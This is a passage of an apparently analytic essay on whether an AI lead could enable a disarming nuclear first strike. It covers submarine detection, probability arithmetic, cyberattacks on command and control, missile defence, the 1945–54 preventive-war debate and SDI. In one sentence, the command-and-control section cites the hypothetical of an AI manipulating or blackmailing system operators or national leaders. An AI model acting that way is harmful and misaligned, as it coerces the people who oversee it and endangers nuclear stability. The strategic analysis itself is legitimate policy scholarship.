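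Forecasts differ on how easy submarines will be to find. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and judged that submarines' advantages in deterring a nuclear attack were "likely to evaporate". In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of sonar data offered a real improvement, and that it was incremental. He saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find now. The two forecasts cover different periods, so they could both be right.

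They also give little information about any particular navy. Cote (2019) stresses that a submarine's chances depend on who owns it, who is hunting it and where. According to Stefanick (2025), American submarines are safe because an adversary can't begin a practical search for them, while Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and stay near home. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the counterforce argument had no valid technical basis for the American submarine fleet. Their objection leaves open whether the argument holds for China's fleet, which matters most if the United States leads in AI.

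Press notes that at times during the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet submarine at sea, and that Moscow often didn't know how vulnerable its submarines were. The commander of a missile truck can at least look for spies and satellites, but a navy may have no sign that its submarines, once its safest weapons, are now its most exposed. Winter-Levy thinks Washington was still never close to being able to carry out a disarming strike, because it would have had to destroy the Soviet land-based missiles at the same time.

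### Why a 99 per cent success rate may not be enough

An attacker has to destroy nearly all of the other state's nuclear forces at once, which is far harder than destroying most of them. If an attack destroys each of *n* launchers independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*^*n*.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
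|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 3 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a defender's 100 launchers will still probably face retaliation. To be 90 per cent sure of avoiding it, the attacker must cut its failure rate tenfold. The defender can offset much of that improvement by building more launchers, or decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from them. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

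But the formula can badly mislead, because launchers don't fail independently. They may depend on the same radio network, follow the same manual or use a hiding technique that the enemy has learned to recognise. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a cyberattack blocks launch orders to all 300 launchers long enough for the attacker to destroy them. The chance that none can retaliate then rises from 5 per cent to about 33 per cent, even though the attacker's missiles are no better. China has a shared weakness of this kind in peacetime because it keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise might concentrate on the storage sites.

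Correlated failures can help an attacker even when its average success rate stays the same. A tracking system might work perfectly 99 times out of 100 and otherwise miss all 100 launchers, perhaps because the defender has fooled it. The attacker would still destroy 99 launchers on average, but it would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of them, compared with 37 per cent when the failures were independent. A planner would therefore need to know both how often the system's errors occur and how they are related, which nobody could learn from a few successful trials.

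A defender should avoid any single weakness shared by its whole force. Press, who is often read as a pessimist about deterrence, thinks a survivable force is still feasible without a large build-up. He recommends a mixture of mobile and hardened weapons, because an attacker would need a different method against each and would have to coordinate the two. For instance, hunting down mobile launchers may take hours, and the first explosions would warn the crews in the silos.

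### Disabling command and control

A state with intact weapons can't retaliate if nobody can give the order. American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 systems, among them infrared satellites that detect launches, radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and communications links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or aim at satellites. It would be little help against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

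Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons themselves are not networked, so an attacker can't hack them directly, but the systems that transmit launch orders could be vulnerable. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could take over an early-warning system outright. He expects instead that attackers could use AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model does, to confuse the system's operators or make them distrust the system. Even an hour's delay might be enough if other forces were already in place to destroy the launchers.

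Fearon points out that the delay would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A defender can keep the most important computers off outside networks, run several communications systems on different frequencies and software, and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Fearon says he has no remedy if an AI could manipulate or blackmail the operators of these systems or the country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would not then be the most urgent problem.

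Cyberattacks on these systems are also difficult to rehearse. If an attacker tests malware on the real network, the defender may find it and conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. The attacker can practise on a replica instead, but the replica's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a system that its owner has worked hard to keep secret. The attack itself carries the same risk of discovery, because the attacker may have to stay inside the network for months.

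Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts say it would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

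Goldstein and Salib expect that a country afraid of AI-guided assassination of its leaders might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. An attacker could then no longer prevent retaliation by killing one person or cutting one cable. These arrangements would also make an accident more likely, because one frightened officer or one software error could start a war.

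### Intercepting what survives

The United States has under 30 minutes to stop a land-based missile launched at it from Russia or China. In that time it must detect the launch, predict the missile's path and hit a warhead moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think American defences could probably stop a single missile but would do much worse against a barrage. They mention a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's arsenal, and are sure it would not stop Russia's.

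If ten warheads survive an attack and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, it has only a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Better radar can improve the odds by leaving time for a second attempt, a method specialists call "shoot-look-shoot". If the second attempt also has a 90 per cent chance of success, the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead and about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Press says that new materials have made some American naval radars 35 times more sensitive, so a few ships could cover an area the size of a continent.

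Missile defence adds most as the last stage of a combined attack. In the earlier example, an attacker destroys each of 100 launchers with probability 0.99. If each launcher carries one warhead and the defence intercepts nine in ten of any that survive, each warhead has one chance in a thousand of getting through, and the chance that none arrives rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Press makes the same argument without these numbers. He doubts that accuracy, sensors or missile defence would transform the balance alone, but worries about all of them together. Fearon and Winter-Levy also discuss the combination, but much of their case is that each task is close to impossible, and an attacker may need only to do each one fairly well.

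The arithmetic is again valid only if failures are independent. One convincing type of decoy could fool every interceptor, and decoys usually cost less than the weapons meant to stop them. American engineers were already studying decoys by 1960, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. AI might learn to tell a decoy from a warhead by tiny differences in heat or movement, but it would need reliable examples, and a state that knew others were watching its missile tests could add misleading signals.

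A government that lost faith in its ballistic missiles could threaten retaliation in other ways. Hypersonic missiles change course in flight, and Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly out of concern about American defences. Fearon adds that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country ahead of time, and asks why this would be harder than smuggling drugs. Goldstein and Salib describe a desperate government threatening to blow up a large stockpile on its own soil, which might damage the global climate. All of these would restore some deterrence, but losing control of a bomb hidden in a foreign port would be terrible, and its discovery could start a war.

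Strategists also disagree about how many retaliatory warheads have to get through before a first strike counts as a failure. Most academic theorists of mutually assured destruction think destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is pointless, since the other tenth would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long taken damage limitation more seriously, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a rival believed that Washington thought this way, even an imperfect first-strike capability could make American threats more credible in a crisis. It would also give the rival a stronger reason to launch early, before most of its forces were destroyed.

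### How well the obstacles would hold up against a large lead

Most of these countermeasures take time, and a rival with a lead of several years and very fast research might not allow enough of it. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, offered sceptics an argument that holds even then. His 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that no computer can be relied on to remove the uncertainty of war.

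Geist's first reason is that more data doesn't help if some of it is false. Lin (2025), in a review with the same title as Geist's book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and that more data can't fully confirm the theory because that data may also be false. AI could make this problem worse by making false data more convincing. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of the book, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would hide a force by using AI-generated fakes, sending false signals and deceiving radars.

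The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. If each of an analyst's 30 reports could be true or false, there are about a billion possible combinations. Ten more reports raise the number to about a trillion. The extra reports may also rule out some combinations, but in the hardest cases the work grows much faster than computing power does. Geist concludes that the calculations for a disarming strike could take far too long to be useful, however advanced the AI. He and Alvin Moon later looked for other fixed limits on AI, from physics as well as computer science, in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which Fearon cites in support of his own list.

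Lin admires the book but finds two gaps in this argument. First, proofs of complexity usually concern the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Second, a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly even when it can't find the perfect one. Nearly correct answers are more useful to a general than to someone planning a disarming strike, for whom relying on a nearly complete list of submarines could be disastrous. The first gap is more serious because whether real launchers are an easy or a hard case depends on how their crews behave, which complexity theory can't determine by itself. Winter-Levy also doesn't go as far as Geist.

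Winter-Levy and Lalwani instead compare how fast a lead in AI turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, forces that were safe will be vulnerable for a time. They think a very rapid advance in AI could change their conclusion, but they expect armed forces to keep absorbing inventions slowly because they must still test equipment, rewrite plans and train people. Fearon similarly argues that an AI may design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but people then have to build factories and agree on thousands of details.

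Pimpale thinks AI could shorten much of this work. He argues that nuclear forces have been safe mainly because destroying them costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, even without better robots. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add missiles faster than the defender can add interceptors. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The country with better AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with the satellites and drones needed to find its rival's forces.

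Pimpale's figures do not quite support his conclusion. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the reversal in the example needs a hundredfold cut. He takes his evidence on costs from two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale anticipates this objection and argues that parts would get cheaper too, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 although its materials cost a few thousand. That is plausible for specialised electronics but less so for fuel or launch sites. The rival's costs would also have to stay high, and if Chinese models remain only months behind, Chinese engineers will get many of the same savings.

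Large construction projects would also be visible. A rival could watch thousands of interceptors go into orbit and start building launchers and decoys in response, although it would eventually lose that contest if Pimpale is right about costs. Better analysis of data that a country already collects is more worrying. The United States could improve its ability to find Chinese launchers by running new software on old satellite images, without any new hardware that China could see. Beijing can't respond to an improvement it doesn't know about, so this possibility, which Winter-Levy raises himself, is an exception to the reassuring history of moves and countermoves.

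China could still take precautions before it had proof. Decoys, random movement and separate communications networks don't require frontier AI, and Lin notes that a state can test them against simulated attacks on its own forces, which it understands much better than its enemy does. A state that had done this would be hard to disarm even for a rival with an AI lead of several years. A state that kept most of its warheads at a few storage sites, or always sent its submarines past the same listening posts, could be vulnerable to a rival with a much smaller lead. The sceptics are right that superintelligence would not automatically cancel nuclear deterrence, but their case depends on the weaker side preparing competently and soon enough.

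### Actual capability and confidence in it

Even a state that could disarm its rival might not know that it could. Fearon doesn't see how anyone could estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no possibility of a full test. An attacker can practise or check some of the steps. The United States learned a good deal about how well it could trail Soviet submarines by doing it, and an AI's estimates of where every Chinese launcher was could occasionally be checked against a photograph. But peacetime practice can't show what crews would do on the first day of a war, or whether all the attacks would work within the same few minutes.

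Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. To order a strike, the president would have to believe the claim and be willing to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on it. Fearon thinks a deliberate attack like this is unlikely because few political aims would justify the risk. He is more worried that, in a crisis or the early days of a war, each side will fear an attack by the other.

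Suppose experts in both countries agreed that an American first strike had an 80 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese weapon. The one-in-five chance of losing cities ought to deter almost any president, but few governments in Beijing's position would rely on American caution if they had a four-in-five chance of being left defenceless if attacked. So a strike can be too uncertain for its planner to attempt and still threatening enough to make its target rearm or attack the AI project behind it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, goes further and warns that fear of an approaching first-strike capability could provoke an attack even if the capability were a fantasy.

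In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people believe a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they believe. During a hype period, a president might overrate a tracking system and Chinese generals might panic about it. A trust gap could leave the stronger side hesitant and the weaker side complacent, which would be fairly stable until someone noticed the mistake.

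States could therefore respond dangerously long before AI can do any of this. Pimpale expects frightened states to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launching at the first warning, and threaten each other's satellites and chip factories before anyone has finished the projects they fear. Launching on warning is especially risky because warnings can be false. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. A government that expected a disarming strike would give an officer in his position less time to decide, or might hand the decision to a machine.

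How leaders talk about AI influences these fears. Lalwani recommends that governments be careful with claims about racing to build a wonder weapon, since rivals may act on them. A commission that tells Congress to launch a Manhattan Project for AGI is making such a claim, whether or not the project could ever locate a rival's submarines.

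## The American atomic monopoly and the debate over preventive war, 1945 to 1954

A state project has given one country a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon only once. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, and for years afterwards it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. It did not start a preventive war in that time, but it also failed to get what it wanted in Eastern Europe.

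### What the bombs could do

The monopoly was weaker than it looked. The table gives the official count and total explosive yield from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, alongside a higher unofficial estimate from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. (NRDC is the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.)

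| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield, megatons | Bombs, NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Even these numbers overstate the early arsenal. In April 1947 it probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. Army Air Forces planners had calculated in September 1945 that a war against another great power would take at least 123 bombs, and by the official count the United States did not have that many until 1949. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Allowing for this, the whole 1949 stockpile could have devastated about as much ground as 14 one-megaton weapons, compared with the 400 used in McNamara's 1967 calculation.

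American planners treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful weapon for the kind of strategic bombing they had used against Germany and Japan. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) examines a series of war plans from 1946 to 1948 that all relied on an early atomic offensive against Soviet industry. He argues that the planners meant to win a war with these bombs and saw deterrence as a secondary benefit.

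In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the air force's plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people, but not to force a surrender. They thought it would confirm Soviet propaganda for most citizens and strengthen their will to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe before it began to run short of fuel. The committee also had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Its members still thought the United States should use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

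The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted that bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union. Their next war plan, Offtackle, assumed that even with atomic weapons the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back as they had from 1942 to 1945.

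### How Moscow responded

The Soviet atomic project was small until the United States used its first bombs. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made it a crash programme under Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief. Holloway thinks Truman's main purpose was to make Japan surrender, but Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union.

Espionage helped the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the Nagasaki one. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, also credits the Soviet scientists' own work and a description of the method that the Americans had published. Historians usually think the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium,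 and it tested its first bomb 20 months after its target date. It did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December 1949.

The test nevertheless came several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the monopoly to last much longer, partly because the United States and Britain were buying up the best uranium ore then known. Soviet engineers made do with poorer ore, and the Soviet Union mined deposits in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States now hopes to preserve its lead in AI in a similar way, by restricting access to chips.

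In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a United Nations committee, proposed international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would surrender its bombs once the controls were working. Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to obstruct their own project early while leaving the Americans a chance to back out later. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China has the same weakness.

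Stalin was also determined not to look intimidated. American diplomats had hoped the bomb would make him more flexible, but at the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945 the Soviet side was stubborn about the postwar settlement. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway concludes that the bomb made Moscow more careful about war but also less willing to compromise.

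Stalin could be stubborn because his conventional forces were also a deterrent. The Soviet Union strengthened its air defences and reorganised its army and air force for large offensives. In a passage of NSC 68 reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Joint Chiefs judged that in 1950 Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. The United States could destroy Soviet cities, but its allies would probably be overrun in the same war.

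In June 1948 Stalin blockaded Berlin's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, by cutting their road, rail and canal links. The Western powers supplied more than two million people by air for almost a year. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to hint that the United States would use atomic weapons to defend it. The planes could not carry atomic bombs, because nobody had modified them to do so.

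The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade. It may have limited what Stalin did next, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes and he lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. But the airlift's success would also explain why he gave up, and the monopoly does not explain why Truman was cautious enough to fly in coal rather than send an armed convoy by road. Many American officials concluded that their mixture of restraint and atomic hints had worked, though there is little evidence that the hints did.

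### The case for striking first

Some people reasoned that if the American advantage was going to disappear, the United States should use it while it could. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who made this argument. Russell mostly wanted to threaten war to force Moscow to accept international control.

In the American armed forces, the argument for preventive war grew out of the theory of air power, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy them on the ground. Major General Orvil Anderson went further in a report on the bombing of Japan. He argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first would be "defensive action and not aggression". A government that thought a rival's AI project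 was meant to disarm it could use the same argument to justify attacking first.

In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by MIT president Karl Compton, recommended that the United States revise its traditional view of what counts as aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. A proposed law would have required the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs marked the paragraphs containing these proposals for Truman's attention and told him that the choice was political, but did not argue against them.

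Gentile treats all this as support for preventive war, but some of it was closer to preemption. Under Anderson's argument, a hostile force under construction was enough to justify an attack, whereas the board's wording would also cover an attack on bombers about to take off.

The public debate peaked in the summer of 1950, after North Korea invaded the South. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the air force chief of staff relieved him of his post.

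### Why Truman and Eisenhower rejected it

The fullest official discussion of preventive war is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy that Paul Nitze's team at the State Department wrote between February and April 1950. *NSC 68* expected the Soviet Union to be able to do disastrous damage to the United States by about 1954. One argument for war was that democracies might not mobilise properly without one. *NSC 68* called this argument powerful "in the light of history", but rejected preventive war for several reasons.

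- An atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia.
- The long war that followed would ruin the free countries of Western Europe, which the United States was trying to protect.
- Responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, and even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just.
- Victory would leave the United States trying to build an international order among people who blamed it for the war.

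The first two reasons depended on the weakness of the American arsenal and would carry less weight if it grew. The other two would apply even to a state that could win easily. NSC 68 left room for preemption, calling for American forces to strike, if possible, before a Soviet blow landed. It also said that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce Moscow into agreements.

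Truman's own objection was simpler. In his memoirs, which Gentile quotes, he wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

Dwight Eisenhower considered preventive war more seriously before rejecting it. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of deterrence became unbearable, the United States might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected strongly.

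By August Eisenhower was publicly dismissing preventive war. He told reporters that he "wouldn't even listen to anyone seriously" who proposed it, according to a transcript held by The American Presidency Project. He reasoned that a war that left several cities in ruins would not have prevented anything.

In December a draft policy paper from the National Security Council (1954) stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". A disputed passage in the draft gave the additional reason that Communist leaders might feel they had no choice but to start a war themselves if they concluded that the United States was bent on one. A secret AI project might create the same fear in Beijing.

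Preventive war therefore had high-level advocates with some access to both presidents, but it never became policy. Neither president set a date for such a war or ordered his government to prepare for one. Several of the reasons for restraint were temporary, so the outcome does not show that the system worked as intended.

### How much the lead was worth

Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) takes its title from the idea that American nuclear superiority would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He argues that this prospect shaped American strategy from 1949 to 1954 more than earlier historians had realised. In his 1999 essay *Making Grand Strategy*, he reads NSC 68 as a plan to build so much military power that the United States could force the Soviet Union to retreat without firing a shot. Nitze accepted that this plan meant "increased risks of general war".

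The United States never carried out the plan. Rearmament needed about two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman's government was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending and had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of 1954. For the AI comparison, it matters that the United States had its most usable advantage after it lost its monopoly. By the official count it had 170 bombs when the monopoly ended and 1,169 in 1953, when the Soviet Union probably had little more than a hundred.

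Other scholars, discussing Trachtenberg's later work in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), accept much of this evidence but resist some of his conclusions. The political scientist Richard Betts credits Trachtenberg with admitting that the documents changed his mind about how common preventive thinking was. But Betts also complains that he understates the difference between preventive and preemptive war and sounds too sympathetic to preventive war. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg portrays them, since they often improvise and follow contradictory policies. If Jervis is right, a memo such as Eisenhower's in 1953 may show a president thinking aloud rather than a government approaching a decision.

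Historians also disagree about whether nuclear superiority gave Washington much leverage. Eisenhower later claimed that his threat to use the bomb produced the Korean armistice of July 1953. Holloway, drawing on Russian archives, gives more weight to Stalin's death that March. He also thinks the Communist victory in China did more than the Soviet bomb to persuade Stalin to support North Korea's attack. When American officials studied using atomic weapons in Korea, they found few good targets, strong opposition from allies and a serious risk of a wider war.

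Holloway finds that the bomb had a clearer effect on the Americans themselves, giving them the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This influence came from reassuring allies rather than coercing an enemy. Trachtenberg's account leaves open what a government with Nitze's views would have done with the arsenal of 1953, and the record of governments that chose not to act on such views cannot settle the question.

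### How an AI lead would differ

In 1945 the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent for the American atomic project to threaten. The National Security Council's 1954 draft still described mutual destruction as "approaching." China already has a deterrent that an American AI breakthrough could endanger, and China could respond out of fear with nuclear weapons.

The Americans who argued for preventive war lived in the leading country, and Moscow had no practical means of bombing the American plants that made uranium and plutonium. The early Cold War is therefore weak evidence that a lagging state would tolerate an AI project it could reach with missiles or malware. It is better evidence that a leader may want to stop its rival from catching up, which the Harrises' plan to disrupt foreign projects also suggests.

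An AI lead could be much easier to use than the atomic one. The bomb was good for little except mass destruction, and Eisenhower and Dulles complained about the taboo against using it. A government could use superior AI to break into networks, find missiles or improve its defences without killing anyone. It could also run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allowed, whereas the Americans had to make plutonium or enriched uranium for every bomb.

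AI also differs from the atomic bomb in that it could speed up the development of its own successors. Suppose one country automates AI research six months before its rival and then progresses five times as fast. By the time the rival automates its research, the leader will have made as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up by the same factor, it will remain six months behind, but those six months will represent a much larger gap in capability than they would have at the old pace.

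Other differences would shorten the lead. The Soviet programme began almost from nothing in August 1945, while Chinese AI laboratories are already close behind the American ones. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviets still had to build an industry to use it. A spy who copied a finished AI model would hand over the product itself, which a country with enough suitable chips could run within days.

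The American debate lasted for most of a decade, which gave both Truman and Eisenhower time to hear the case for preventive war and reject it. A government that expected its AI lead to last six months would have to decide within weeks whether to use it, and a rival that feared that lead would have to decide just as quickly whether to act.

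## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet response

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads that could reach the United States, a deterrent it had lacked in 1945. On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research effort meant to make those warheads useless. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, is the closest precedent for a national AI project because it was meant to free the United States from mutual vulnerability while both countries still depended on that vulnerability for their safety.

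### What Reagan announced

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan acknowledged that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. He wanted to replace it, and hoped scientists could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (Air & Space Forces Association, *The Star Wars Speech*, 2004). He wrote in *Diary Entry* (1983) that work on the speech had taken about 72 hours and gone "right down to deadline". He had no design or organisation to announce, and the programme did not formally exist until January 1984.

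SDI's planners imagined several layers of defence, which would attack missiles while their engines were burning, then warheads in space, then any that re-entered the atmosphere. They studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. Interceptors were closer to existing technology, but an enemy could shoot them down or build more missiles. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68 and now advised Reagan on arms control, set a sensible test in 1985, which was that a defence had to survive an attack on itself and that adding to it had to cost less than overcoming the addition. Nobody showed that an SDI design could pass this test. The United States spent more than $60 billion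 by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

### Why a shield can look like part of an attack

Reagan conceded in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Even a shield too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few warheads that survived a first strike.

American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, quotes an estimate from the period that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation. Soviet leaders had other reasons to suspect that the United States was planning a first strike. It was building more accurate missiles and was about to station some in Europe, where they could reach Soviet targets at very short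 notice. In 1967 McNamara had struggled to persuade Kosygin that missile defences were dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, made much the same argument to Washington and accused Reagan of trying to take away the Soviet ability to retaliate.

### Moscow starts to copy the programme

Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* criticizes most histories of SDI for relying almost entirely on American sources. Podvig worked instead from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The papers show less alarm among Soviet planners in 1983 than Andropov's words suggest. The commission that supervised the defence industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of that year, and none concerned Reagan's initiative. In August Moscow proposed a ban on space weapons and stopped testing its anti-satellite systems, but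 Podvig traces both steps mainly to earlier diplomacy.

Soviet scientists were also sceptical. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov judged that neither country was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already abandoned a laser programme for missile defence in 1978 after disappointing results.

Moscow still began to copy SDI. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based defences and the other mainly for space-based weapons, to prepare the technology by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own missile defence. The pressure came largely from the defence industry, which saw a chance to fund its existing projects. Podvig finds that concerns about stability played essentially no part in the industry's decisions.

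The most ambitious project was Skif, which began in 1976 and aimed to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit. It still had no suitable laser in 1985, so the government ordered engineers to launch a mock-up quickly. By the time the spacecraft was ready, the Soviet government was trying to restrict such weapons by treaty, and officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The rocket flew in May 1987, but a software error stopped the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig suspects the failure saved the government from diplomatic embarrassment.

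### The bargaining at Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The two men met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains records from both sides.

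The dispute was over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers had agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. Duck of Minerva's *Nuclear Disarmament* (2011) quotes the American offer. For five years, both countries would limit themselves to the research, development and testing that the treaty allowed, while halving their strategic arsenals. They would eliminate their remaining ballistic missiles over the next five years, after which either could deploy missile defences. Gorbachev wanted all testing of space defences confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the offers lapsed.

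Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating in a world without missiles. From Gorbachev's perspective, it would arrive just when the Soviet Union had the fewest weapons to overwhelm it. Reagan promised to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. The Archive concluded that a deal to abolish nuclear weapons was close but needed "an exceptional level of trust", in an announcement that History News Network reprinted as *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit*. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence would require similar trust from Beijing.

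### Building around the shield

Two days after the summit, the Soviet leadership asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. By July 1987 they had a detailed plan, much of it using proven and fairly cheap technology. Missiles could have engines that burned out sooner, which left less time to hit them. They could spin, or carry heat-absorbing coatings, so that a laser took longer to burn through. Warheads could manoeuvre, glide or travel among decoys. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so one target would become eight early in the flight.

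A companion programme would attack the American satellites directly. Soviet engineers discussed putting up to 100 anti-satellite interceptors on missiles in existing silos and tested one in a suborbital flight in November 1990.

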